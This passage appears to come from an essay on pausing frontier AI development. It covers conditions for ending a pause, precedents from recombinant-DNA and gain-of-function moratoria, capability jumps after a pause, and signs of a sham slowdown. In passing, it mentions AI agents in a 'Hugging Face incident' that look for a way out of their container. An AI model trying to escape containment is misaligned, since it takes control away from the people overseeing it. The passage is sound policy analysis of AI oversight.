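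A company might instead resume when a rival catches up or refuses to stop. This protects the company's lead, but it has to judge the rival on poor evidence, so a rumor could end the pause. If two companies each resume because they suspect the other is about to, both will have stopped for nothing. A rival that knows the condition can also keep scaling and wait for the pause to end.

Leaving the decision to an outside body removes the company's conflict of interest. The body needs enough experts to judge the evidence and enough independence to resist pressure from the company and politicians. It may be slow, or reluctant to approve anything for fear of blame.

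A combination would be better than any one of these. For example, Anthropic could have promised not to start before mid-January, published the security and alignment tests its new safeguards had to pass, and asked METR to confirm the results. If the tests weren't complete by then, it could have explained every six weeks what was missing. Anthropic could still have given up, but it would have had to do so publicly.

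### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976, which formally replaced the moratorium.

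The biologists used the time to sort experiments by risk, set four levels of physical containment and develop a weakened strain of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared. But the biologists had an easier task than AI developers do. Few laboratories could do the work, hardly any business depended on it yet, and, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, a weakened bacterium can't look for a way out of its container.

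The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

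The three-year pause produced a long study of risks and benefits, but the time was not well used. The new review process covered only research the department funded, and reviewers worked largely out of public view and examined only a few projects in the years that followed. Scientists still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding. The government had resumed funding once it had a procedure for making decisions, without settling the question that had led to the pause.

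### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause often argue that chips and ideas accumulate during it, so capabilities jump when it ends. Suppose more chips and better algorithms each triple the effective scale of models every year, a ninefold increase together. If a company stops large training runs for a year but keeps buying chips and improving algorithms, its next model could be nine times the scale of its last. Without the pause, researchers and the public could have adjusted to several smaller steps. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay would make its next model about 1.3 times the scale it would have had in November.

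The jump would take the company at most to where it would have been without the pause, and probably not quite that far, but the progress would come all at once. That can be worse than no pause if safety researchers needed the intermediate models to find problems, or if a rival steals the unused ideas and uses them to train a model first.

Both problems are much smaller if the pause also covers research. In the example, if algorithms did not improve during the year, only the chips would accumulate and the jump would be threefold. Lifland concludes from the danger of a software overhang that companies should slow research as well as training, rather than avoid slowing down.

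A gradual restart also helps. Suppose the company may train a model three times the scale of its last one when the pause ends, then triple the scale again after three months and once more after six. The third model would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the scale of the last one before the pause. The company would then have caught up, since 18 months of ninefold annual growth would have taken it to the same scale. People would have three models to study instead of one, and time to stop if the first went wrong. Catching up in six months is still fast, so smaller steps would be safer. But a company that fears its rivals will be tempted to skip steps, so the limits on each one need to be in place before the pause ends.

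### Signs of a slowdown in name only

Outsiders should suspect that little has really changed if they see several of these signs:

- The company halts one kind of training, but the share of its computing power going to capabilities work stays the same.
- It won't let an evaluator see when it had planned to start the delayed training run.
- Staff who moved to safety return as soon as training resumes, or the company hires replacements for their old jobs.
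- A series of stronger models appears, but the company calls each one a minor upgrade, so the waiting period never applies.
- Its older models, or a competitor's, do the research that its newest model may not do, and the work goes on at the same speed.
- Evaluators lose access, or can't say whether the company kept its promise.
- The first model after the pause is a much bigger step than usual.
- The company announces that it is satisfied with its safety work but doesn't publish the standard it used or any evidence that it met it. If Anthropic does this in January, outsiders will have no way to tell its delay from a gap in the training schedule.
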